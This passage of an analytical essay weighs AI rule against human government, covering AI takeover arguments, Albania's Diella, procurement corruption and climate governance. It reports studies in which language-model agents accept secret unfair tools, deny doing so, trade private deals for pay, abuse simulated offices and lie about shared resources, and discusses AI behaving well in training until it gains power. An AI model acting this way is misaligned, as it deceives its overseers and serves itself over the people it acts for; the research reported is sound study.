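Some replies to the essay dispute that there would be a single winner. Dozens of organisations in rival countries are developing AI, so several superintelligences might keep each other in check. A government would probably notice a project on the verge of dominance and step in. People inside the project might leak or sabotage its plans. Other replies point out that the United States could not create stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite overwhelming military superiority, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led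 the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not take over the country.

These historical comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. A bomb can't collect taxes or run a police force, and the American occupations depended on local people who could refuse to cooperate. The fear is that a superintelligence could replace those people. The argument from rivals is stronger. Goldstein and Salib note that a well-known argument that one set of values could be locked in permanently assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No institution has ever had that, and they see no obvious path to one from within a liberal democracy. One possible path is for voters and officials to hand one office after another to the same AI system.

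Democracies can also fail without a dominant institution. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects AI to reduce rulers' need for their citizens. AI could also help autocrats handle information, which they have long done poorly. According to a study von Knebel cites, only about one in five democracies that start to become autocratic avoids breakdown.

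A superintelligence might not need to break the law to control politics. One commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* expects that it could manipulate public opinion to produce any political result, so that elections would continue but be meaningless. Another replies that different AIs could limit each other's attempts to persuade the public. Both claims are speculative, since today's chatbots shift voting intentions by only a few points.

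### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025), in a rough research note titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, questions whether human control would be better than AI control if a single person or small group had used AI to seize power. People who worry about AI takeover often assume that it would be better for humans to stay in control.

Davidson begins by comparing the average AI system with the average person, and expects the AI system to live up to human moral standards better. Developers train current models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them constantly during training. Evolution, by contrast, favored selfishness in humans whenever it was advantageous, and ordinary life still rewards it to some extent.

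But the average person doesn't take over the world, so we have to compare the people who would with the AI systems that would. That comparison depends on the spread of values as well as the average. We know roughly what people want, and much less about what future AI systems will want, so the range of possible AI values is wider. The invented figures below illustrate the effect. In this example, values are scored from bad to good, the scores follow a bell curve, and any person or AI system that scores below 30 would seize power.

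| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share scoring below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| AI systems | 60 | 25 | 12% | 18 |

The AI systems have better values on average, yet the ones that would seize power have worse values than the people who would.

Davidson then argues that this picture is partly wrong, because seizing power depends mainly on whether someone respects the law and other people's freedom. An AI with good goals might take over to achieve them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI's training in obedience had failed, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to the score in the table, the AI systems that took over would still average 60.

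Davidson thinks people who seize power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. A ruler who already had everything might behave better, having less to gain from mistreating people. An AI would probably also make fewer catastrophic mistakes, although a human ruler could ask one for advice. Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. The note's main caveat is that future systems may learn mostly from tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards getting things done more than kindness. Such a system might use the future for something people would find worthless.

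Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected most strongly to the first step of its argument. They argued that a capable system that wanted power would behave well in training whatever its goals, because that earns the reward, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do once in control. They added that training by trial and error often produces goals the trainers did not intend. Several thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that takes over may be fairly benign, but if it is hard, Davidson's optimistic average is wrong.

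The other main objection was that AI rule could lead to human extinction. Hardly any human wants everyone else dead, since even tyrants want other people to admire or fear them, but an AI might have no use for people at all. Under a tyrant, things could still improve one day. One commenter replied that tyrants have always needed other people, and that Hitler, who relied on cooperation to stay in power, might have killed almost all of humanity if he had had machines to replace everyone.

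What people should try to prevent depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues say that coups would deserve more work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people study them. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter answered that this ratio could make a coup desirable. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20 per cent. The expected loss is then 20 per cent of that value without a coup, and 10 per cent with a coup that rules out an AI takeover.

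The calculation assumes that a coup is as likely to replace an AI takeover as it is to replace a good outcome. That seems doubtful, because this kind of coup needs AI that reliably obeys its owner, and such AI is less likely to take over. Most successful coups would therefore probably happen in worlds that would otherwise have turned out well.

Davidson compares rulers who seize power, which an elected AI would not have to do. Its values might therefore be closer to those of the average AI, the more favourable side of Davidson's comparison. But voters would choose an AI for its good behaviour, and one that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it won.

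One commenter, frustrated with governments, proposed an AI guardian as a branch of a world government. It would serve a fixed term, after which humanity could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Other commenters doubted that a system that kept learning would stay trustworthy, and one saw an advantage in appointing a model that could not change in office. Voters could judge such a model on a consistent record, but any hidden loyalty would also last the whole term.

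## Whether AI would reduce corruption

The case for AI rule is probably strongest on corruption. An official who awards a road contract may have a cousin in the building trade, a campaign donor to repay or a retirement to pay for. An AI system has none of these. Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister who appointed Diella, argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and does not fear reprisals. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that he calls Albania "a country of cousins", where dealings are rarely quite fair because everyone knows someone.

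Software could also read every contract, which no audit office has the staff to do. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) describes a Brazilian tender for cleaning products. The law required three bids from different suppliers, and the town had three, but all offered food, in the same layout and with the same mistakes. Auditors eventually noticed, but software could have flagged the bids the day they arrived. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) proposes an AI auditor that would check Greek public bodies' decisions as soon as they appear online.

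*FOPPA* (2023), which describes a database of French public contracts, cites World Bank estimates that corruption influences about $1.5 trillion of public contracts and that bribes in public purchasing total about $200 billion a year. Both figures are old and rough.

Electing more honest people may not be enough to end corruption. *Practices of public procurement and the risk of corrupt behavior* (Falcón-Cortés, Aldana and Larralde, 2021) examined more than 1.5 million Mexican contracts from 2013 to 2020, a period in which a government that had promised a crackdown on corruption took office. Spending on companies that turned out to be corrupt fell substantially under the new government. But officials kept many of the contracting habits that had benefited those companies, and some of the changes they made suggested a greater risk of corruption. A supporter of AI rule could argue that Mexico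 needed to replace the contracting process rather than the politicians.

### Monopoly, discretion and accountability

In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the economist Robert Klitgaard wrote that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but it makes a good checklist. If only one inspector can approve new houses in a town, and that inspector may refuse for vague reasons and never has to explain a decision, builders will soon start offering bribes.

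AI could reduce corruption mainly by limiting officials' discretion. If software approves every house that meets published measurements, inspectors can no longer sell approvals. Accountability could also rise, because software can record every decision and compare it with thousands of similar ones. But accountability could fall if officials sign whatever the system proposes and cannot explain the decisions afterwards.

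AI would probably increase monopoly over public decisions. Suppose 200 town halls each have one purchasing officer, who awards €5 million of contracts a year. A company that bribes one officer can win at most €5 million. If all 200 town halls use the same AI system, a company that bribes the person who configures it could influence €1 billion. If each officer has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and so does the configurer, the expected amount under corrupt control is €50 million either way. But the configurer's help is worth 200 times as much as one officer's, so companies can offer a far larger bribe, and the configurer's chance of being corrupt would probably rise above 5 per cent. However, watching one person closely costs much less than watching 200.

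### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which answers to the prime minister, runs the portal and developed the assistant with Microsoft. By September, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government's description in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

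On 11 September 2025 Rama announced that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025). He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Yet El País quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. That would make Diella an adviser rather than the delegated decision-maker his announcement described.

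The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). They did not list Diella among the ministers. On 18 September the government played parliament a three-minute speech in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, claimed to have "no personal ambition or interests". Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, describes opposition members banging on their tables until the session ended after 25 minutes. They believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

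In practice, Diella went on answering questions about paperwork. An IT specialist told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. In January 2026 HuffPost's *El colmo de la corrupción* still described it as an interface for requesting documents and appointments, with the evaluation of bids as the next step. Even this may have reduced some corruption, because people had long paid clerks to speed up their papers, and an online portal lets them avoid the clerk. However, putting forms online would have the same benefit without an AI minister.

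On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, announced measures against eight people, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). They included the director of the agency AKSHI, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, who were both placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect a criminal group of fixing the agency's tenders and of using threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. One businessman was allegedly kidnapped. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that investigators were examining 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining servers.

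The case was still open in November 2026. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that a court had released Delibashi from house arrest in March, and that Karçanaj only had to report to prosecutors, who had seized assets worth €40 million from her and four other suspects. The two officials are accused of, among other things, favouring companies through unlawfully written tender criteria.

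Nobody has accused Diella of anything, since it had no part in these tenders. But an AI evaluator might not have stopped the alleged scheme, because it would have scored the bids against the unlawful criteria. If a rival company had been threatened into withdrawing its appeal, the file would have recorded the withdrawal but not the threat. Human prosecutors, whose office the government does not run, found the evidence so far.

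The best-known story about Diella and bribery is false. In early December 2025, a Croatian satirical site joked that police had arrested Albania's AI minister for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoins. *How "Diella" Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) traces how Pravda, a network of websites that automatically republishes pro-Kremlin material, presented the joke as news in several languages. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house, then repeated it at a meeting with President Putin. The real arrests came less than two weeks after the joke, which made the false story easier to believe.

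### The court ruling

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministry without a basis in the constitution, and that only real people can be ministers. The court considered the case in May 2026 and rejected the request on 8 October by a majority, without deciding whether the decrees were constitutional.

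Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full the court's three reasons for rejecting the complaint. The court can review general rules, but these provisions applied only to Rama. It can settle disputes between institutions, but nobody had taken a power away from the members who complained. It can examine whether an official is eligible for office, but Diella was not an official. The full judgment, published on 9 November, describes Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The court saw it as a tool to help process data faster, especially in public purchasing.

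The decrees stayed in force because the court found that the "minister" held no office. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that the court should have ruled on the substance of the case, because a minister has to be a person who bears political and legal responsibility.

The majority also held that using a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, so the official who holds the power remains responsible for it. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wanted a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. On a plain reading, these limits rule out the original promise that Diella would award tenders itself.

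On 17 November the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. Rama said that work on the electronic system was only now ready to begin, 14 months after he announced the minister. The Media and Information Agency, the government's press office, explains in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that Diella will draw on more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation, while people make the decisions. A second system, Gjoni, will join it. Rama now says that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*.

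### What electronic tendering and automatic checks have changed

Governments moved tenders online long before any had an AI minister. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel et al., 2016) compared parts of India and Indonesia that adopted electronic tendering at different times. It found no evidence that governments paid less, but roads in India were better, Indonesian projects had fewer delays, and more of the winning companies came from outside the region. Online tendering seems to have let better companies in, which is a gain even if prices didn't fall.

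An electronic record does not stop officials from evading the rules. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied Colombia's procurement records from 2011 to 2026 in *Discretion at the Margin*. For purchases up to a limit, Colombian law allows a quick procedure with a five-day invitation and an award to the lowest price. Purchases above the limit require more competition. The limit depends on the public body's budget and changes every January with the minimum wage. For the smallest bodies, it was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025.

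Purchases piled up just below the small-purchase limit, and the pile moved when the limit did, as would be expected if officials were understating values to stay under it. There were 49,631 more purchases just below the limit than a smooth distribution would produce, and this excess made up 86 per cent of all purchases in the last 5 per cent below it. At the higher limit, above which a full public tender is compulsory, the excess was 3,157. Those contracts attracted 3.5 bidders on average, against 7 just above the limit, and brought a discount of 4.6 per cent instead of 8.7 per cent. Officials enlarged almost half of them past the limit after the award.

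Some officials may only have wanted to avoid paperwork. Even so, if software flagged every purchase in that last 5 per cent, about 86 per cent of the flagged purchases would have manipulated values. The software would probably become less reliable once officials knew about it, because they could set values at 90 per cent of the limit instead.

Colombia's ban on awarding contracts without competition before presidential elections had a similar effect. These contracts fell by 95 per cent during the four-month ban, but rose by 209 per cent in the two weeks before it began. Officials obeyed the rule almost completely, but moved much of the business earlier.

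Common red flags have the same weakness. *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption* (2022) reports that the share of contracts with only one bidder is correlated with other measures of corruption. Rama says this share was 23 per cent in Albania in 2025, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union, and that contracts negotiated without a public notice fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent. If he is right, Albania achieved these results before any AI judged a bid. But prosecutors in the AKSHI case also allege sham participation in tenders, and a fake second bidder keeps a contract from being flagged as single-bid.

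Machine learning can find patterns that fixed indicators miss. Transparency International Ukraine reported in 2018 that its Dozorro software, which learned from experts' judgements of past tenders, found about four times as many tenders with signs of collusion as the older indicators did. Someone still has to investigate these suspicions. Software trained on known cases also learns less about the most effective corruption rings, because they avoid detection the longest.

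An experiment in Indonesia gives an idea of how much checking everything could reduce corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken describes more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. The usual chance of an audit was about 4 per cent, but some villages learned in advance that they would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Without the extra audits, about 28 per cent of the spending was missing. Guaranteed audits reduced that share by eight percentage points, less than a third. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the paid work to their relatives.

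AI could make some checks easy for anything recorded in a file. But it could not tell from an invoice how thick a road was unless somebody dug the road up or a sensor measured it.

### Where the corruption goes

Even if an AI system evaluates bids, a corrupt official can influence the result before the bids arrive. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) notes that officials can design a tender for a single company. They can do this without naming the company. In the invented example below, the cheaper bid gets full marks for price, the more experienced company gets full marks for experience, and the other bid in each case gets marks in proportion.

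| Company | Price | Similar projects | Score if price counts for 80 and experience for 20 | Score if price counts for 60 and experience for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 million | 6 | 92 | 84 |
| B | €12 million | 10 | 87 | 90 |

An official who wants company B to win only has to choose the second set of weights, and the public pays €2 million more. The software calculates both columns correctly and both sets of weights are easy to defend, so an investigator would need evidence of why the official chose one over the other.

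The people who supply the data also gain influence. Under Albania's plan, companies would no longer have to collect certificates, because Diella would take the information from public registers. This would remove many small opportunities for bribery, but a clerk could get a bidder disqualified by entering a false tax debt the day before a deadline, perhaps without the bidder finding out in time.

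Whoever runs the system can change its settings, secretly make it favour someone or switch it off. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) reports that Andi Hoxhaj, a legal expert at King's College London, asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up to let dubious contracts through. In 2019, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese system called Zero Trust had flagged 8,721 officials for suspected embezzlement, abuse of power and similar offences since 2012, but that several local governments had stopped using it. Unless someone independent controls such a system, it needs the continued support of officials.

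In Colombia, local governments under elected mayors and governors understated small purchases more often than national agencies with appointed heads. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest two reasons. Mayors and governors cannot stand for immediate re-election, and earlier research found that politicians repay campaign donors with small contracts. An AI candidate would have no debts, but its human proxy or party would still need campaign money, and donors might expect to help choose the criteria.

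### Offering a machine a bribe

A language model has no personal need for money, but it has learned from human writing and from training that rewards it for reaching goals, so whether it would accept something like a bribe has to be tested. The closest test so far is *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which offered models secret tools that would give them an advantage over their competitors.

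The wording of the offer strongly affected whether models accepted it. When it described the tools as secret and unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused. When it left out the unfairness but kept the access private, Claude accepted one tool every time and the other 49 per cent of the time, and Qwen accepted them 58 and 90 per cent of the time. Explicit ethical warnings reduced acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16 per cent. Some newer models denied having accepted a tool when only their public report was visible. People who offer bribes rarely call them bribes, so a test that labels them honestly would make a model look safer than it is.

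Paying models for holding office also changed their behaviour. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models played a game in which some of them were managers. When managers had no salary, only Claude and Qwen made private deals. When managers earned five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to make them too, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns. GPT-4o made none with or without a salary. A private deal in a game is not necessarily corrupt, but the result casts doubt on the claim that machines have no interests, because a salary was enough to give some models an interest in the position.

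In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) put models in charge of simulated institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament, under three invented systems of government. A separate model then read the transcripts and marked abuses such as trading favours. GPT-5 mini committed at least one serious abuse in 30 per cent of runs under the system with the most shared oversight and in 75 per cent under the most centralised one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from zero to 60 per cent across the systems and was highest under the federal one. One small Qwen model committed at least one serious abuse in every run.

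The researchers conclude that, except for models that fail everywhere, the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model. Judging by the percentages, they did only about ten runs for each combination, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the simulations were very different from a real purchasing office. But the conclusion is consistent with Klitgaard's formula, which is about the conditions people work under rather than their character.

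Companies bidding for government contracts may not need to bribe anyone if they can fool the AI that evaluates their bids. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the use of language models to judge search results, warns that early research found these models vulnerable to keyword stuffing, and that knowing how a model judges makes it easier to manipulate. A company bidding for a hospital contract could write 500 versions of its proposal, score them all with a commercial model similar to the government's, and submit the one that scored best. Human evaluators have weaknesses too, but a bidder can't test hundreds of drafts on them first. The government could keep the model and its instructions secret, but then honest companies could not check whether it had scored their bids fairly.

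## Whether AI would protect the environment better

Elected governments often protect the environment badly, and people usually give four reasons: politicians serve short terms, future people have no vote, polluting industries lobby harder than the people they harm, and no one governs the air and oceans that countries share. AI could help wherever the problem is a lack of knowledge, but when one group gains at another's expense, an AI system can't settle the conflict without favoring one of them.

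### What causes weak environmental policy

Elected politicians neglect distant environmental risks partly because voters don't know enough about them. A minister who faces an election in two years gets little credit for a sea wall that a town will need in 30 years. Better forecasts could help by showing voters on a particular street that the sea will probably reach their houses in 2055. But some of those voters don't expect to live there by then and would rather have a new clinic now. An AI system that never faced an election could build the wall anyway, but it would be overruling the people who wanted the clinic.

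People neglect future generations mostly because their interests conflict, since protecting future people costs money today. Economists usually handle this by discounting, which means giving a cost less weight the later it falls. Suppose a factory's waste will do €1 billion of damage in 100 years, and cleaning it up now would cost €50 million. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the damage counts as about €370 million today, so the clean-up is worth paying for. At 5 per cent it counts as less than €8 million, so it isn't. AI could improve the estimate of the damage, and perhaps of how rich people will be by then, but it can't discover how much a person born in 2100 ought to count. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, imagines a standard under which only governments that gave future people formal standing would be legitimate, but somebody alive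 now would still have to speak for them.

Industry influence creates the clearest conflict of interest. Suppose a rule against a pesticide would save ten million people €5 a year each and cost one manufacturer €30 million. The rule would bring a net gain of €20 million, but the manufacturer will hire lobbyists to fight it, while few people will campaign over €5. More knowledge would help little here, since the company already knows what its product does. An AI system would owe the lobbyists nothing, but its party might, as with public contracts. Knowledge matters more when companies hide what they do, because software can spot illegal logging or dumping in satellite images. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, caution that better monitoring helps only where a government is strong enough to act on it.

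Some ordinary people oppose climate policies too. Mittiga mentions Washington State, where voters rejected a carbon tax, and France, where the yellow vest protesters fought a rise in fuel taxes. These people may have understood climate change well and still not wanted to pay more for fuel to address it.

Protecting resources that cross borders is also difficult because a country can lose by acting alone. If it spends €10 billion on cutting emissions and prevents €30 billion of damage worldwide, but only €1 billion of that damage would have fallen at home, it loses €9 billion. AI could help by checking whether other countries keep their promises, which makes a treaty easier to trust. But countries would still have to bargain over how much each one cuts, which calculation alone can't settle. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2020) argues that this account gives too much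 weight to cooperation between countries, and that the main conflict is within each country, between those who would win and lose from climate policy. If this is right, AI-run governments that trusted each other completely would still face conflicts at home, such as over what to do about coal miners.

### Choosing which places to protect

Conservation planning is the best case for AI because much of it is a problem of knowledge. A planner can afford to protect only some places and must choose which ones, and in what order, while the climate changes and species move. A standard tool, Marxan, calculates a single plan from a snapshot of the data. In 2022 Daniele Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN, which learns by trial and error in a simulated environment and can change its plan over time. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Urban Biodiversity* (2025), CAPTAIN lost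 up to 18.5 per cent fewer species than Marxan on the same budget. In simulations of Madagascar's native trees, it met its conservation targets 68 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Marxan.

Silvestro also worked on a successor. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) used data on 583 species in the seas around New Zealand and let the software protect 17,000 squares of a map. The simulation ended with 60 species critically endangered when nothing was protected and five or six under the AI plans. Much of the improvement in the next most serious category, endangered, came from choosing in smaller steps. Four species ended up endangered when the software picked 1,000 squares at a time, and none did when the same method picked 50 at a time.

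These figures come from a model of the sea. They compare the software with no protection at all, so they don't show how much better it would do than New Zealand's own planners with the same 17,000 squares. Quintero Ossa and colleagues used one climate scenario and trained each version once. They also added random disturbances, such as marine heatwaves, but the results were the same in all ten draws, which suggests that the disturbances were too mild to test anything.

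Two versions of the software did almost equally well, with 545 and 540 species in the safest category and five critically endangered in each, but the areas they chose differed by 48 per cent. So there may be many good maps, and each would close different fishing grounds. The software can show that both maps save the species, but it can't determine which harbour's boats should stay in port. Machen and Pearce argue that climate policy often has no single best answer, and that the weights inside a model are political choices which the public rarely sees. They also worry that AI will leave out whatever is hard to put into numbers, such as what farmers have learned about their own land.

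Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that such tools should inform the people who decide, not carry out the protection themselves. A government could publish five maps instead of one, each saving about the same number of species, so that people in the harbours could argue over which to use.

### AI agents sharing a lake

If several countries adopted AI rule, each system would presumably serve its own country. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Cooperate or Collapse*, using GovSim, a simulation they built for language models. Five AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish cannot recover.

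Each agent can sustainably take ten tons a month, because the 50 tons left double to 100. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. The next month 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents try to take 60 tons but only 40 are left. They catch 160 tons in all, compared with the 600 they would have caught over a year at ten tons each per month.

Most of the 15 models failed. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios, a pasture and a river. Telling agents to ask what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last longer. Adding one greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones may plan better, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

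Building the question "what if everyone did the same?" into training can work very well. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes simple learning agents, not language models, trained this way. The fish in their lake lasted all 12 months, and each agent caught 113 tons on average, close to the 120 tons that catching ten a month would bring. But all the agents in that game were in the same position, and countries are not. A poor country might ask what would happen if everyone emitted as much per person as it does, while a rich one might ask what would happen if everyone cut emissions by the same percentage. Both would be reasoning properly, but their answers would divide the cost of cutting emissions very differently.

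*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether one AI system serving everybody would do better than separate ones, using budgets and calendars instead of fish. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, they achieved 30 per cent. Many agents in the larger groups never did anything.

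That is a weak argument for a single green world government, even apart from the concentration of power. Paliskara and colleagues could score the results because they had given every job a value, but there are no agreed values for a Bolivian forest and a Norwegian oil field. Separate agents also did well when they had clear rules. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from about 70 to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent of the single agent without those instructions. Between countries, the nearest equivalent to such instructions is a treaty.

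Giving one agent more power than the others can make a group more likely to exhaust a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of money that doubled after each round, up to a limit. In one version, three agents took their shares and then a "king" could take everything that was left. Across 11 models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 73 per cent lower than when the agents had equal power, and 87 per cent lower if the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

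GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a test of how much it could safely take, but as king it emptied the pool at once, so ignorance does not explain the overuse. The king earned more in each round by taking more, which gave it a conflict of interests. Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, kept the pool from running out in every run with an honest king, though there were only five runs of each. The country or company behind a real AI ruler would have a stake in how resources are used, even if the AI itself had none.

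Leaders can also help in these games. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, let AI agents vote each round between candidates with different harvest plans. Elected leadership more than doubled the time the resource lasted. These leaders could propose a plan and report on the catch, but they had no right to take whatever was left, and the others could vote them out a round later. I would not read much about human elections into this, but the difference between the two kinds of leader suggests that such limits may matter.

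In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote their own fishing laws and voted on them. In the hardest version, the lake could not feed all five agents. They proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel a member, but voted them down. Someone who cares only about the lake would call this a failure, but the member who would have gone hungry would disagree.

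### Governing without voters

Supporters of a green government that doesn't answer to voters argue that nearly all rich democracies have failed to deal with climate change, and that voters have defeated even modest measures. They say some poorer authoritarian countries have adopted strict climate policies, and several lead in making solar panels and batteries. They also argue that a government's first duty is to keep people alive, that most people accepted severe limits on their freedom during the Covid-19 pandemic for that reason, and that climate change could be a worse threat.

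Mittiga gives the most careful version of this argument. He thinks a government must be able to keep its citizens safe, which he calls foundational legitimacy, before questions about rights and elections arise. Safety is normally compatible with rights and elections, but in an emergency it may have to come first. He means this as a warning, not a recommendation, because he wants governments to act early enough that nobody has to choose between them.

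In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) describes a scenario he calls the Green Leviathan, in which an AI system governs people for their own good because they can't be trusted with their freedom and use it to wreck the planet. He compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks free will is a burden the Church should take away.

Governments without voters have not protected the environment better than democracies so far. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, find fairly robust evidence that liberal democracies adopt stricter climate policies and cut emissions more than autocracies with similar incomes, although almost none of these democracies is doing enough. They credit free research, public debate and leaders who have to answer to citizens. Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate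 Change?*, likewise thinks researchers have been too optimistic about authoritarian governments.

Bernauer and Böhmelt also studied what happened when countries became less democratic, using data on 160 countries from 1991 to 2022. They expected that climate policy might get worse, but found no significant effect on policies or emissions. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't support the view that authoritarian rule would be better for the climate, because policy did not improve either. The study is only a rough test of that view, since governments rarely weaken democracy in order to save the climate.

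Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025), in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, found that democracies have lower emissions partly because they move pollution to other countries. If a country closes its steel mills and imports steel, its own emissions fall, but the world's may not. An AI system with a target for national emissions might do the same thing more thoroughly.

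Flint, Michigan, shows on a small scale what can happen when officials don't need votes. In 2011 the state put the nearly bankrupt city under appointed managers, who took over the powers of the mayor and council. In 2014 the city switched to cheaper river water without the treatment that stops old pipes from leaching lead. Residents complained for months about the colour and the smell. In March 2015 the council voted to go back to the old supply, and the manager refused. Good software might have warned the managers about the pipes, but residents had already been warning them about the water and had no way to vote them out.

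Nobody has tried AI rule, and it could differ from all these cases. An AI might be better informed than any autocrat. But a ruler still depends on people who can complain safely, publish measurements and embarrass officials, and an AI that got its data from frightened officials would be misled by their lies.

Some critics reject the choice between democracy and the climate. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* replies to Mittiga that Western countries have failed on the climate because they are not democratic enough. Coeckelbergh prefers a middle way, such as European environmental regulation, and wants to define freedom by what people can do with their lives. On that view, a farmer whose land has turned to desert has lost freedom, and a law that prevents such a loss may leave people freer.

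### AI's own use of power and water

An AI ruler would have to regulate an industry it depends on. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a summary by the International Energy Agency, reports that their demand grew by 17 per cent in 2025 while the world's grew by 3 per cent, which would bring their share to about 1.7 per cent. Demand from centres that focus on AI grew by 50 per cent in one year, according to agency figures reported by Enlit, an energy trade publication. The agency expects data centres' total electricity use to double by 2030.

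These numbers are smaller than the political argument suggests. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still caused most of the growth in demand. The energy used for each AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, though people keep finding more tasks. Local demand can still be huge. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed British data centres could need 50 gigawatts if developers built all of them, five more than the country's current peak demand.

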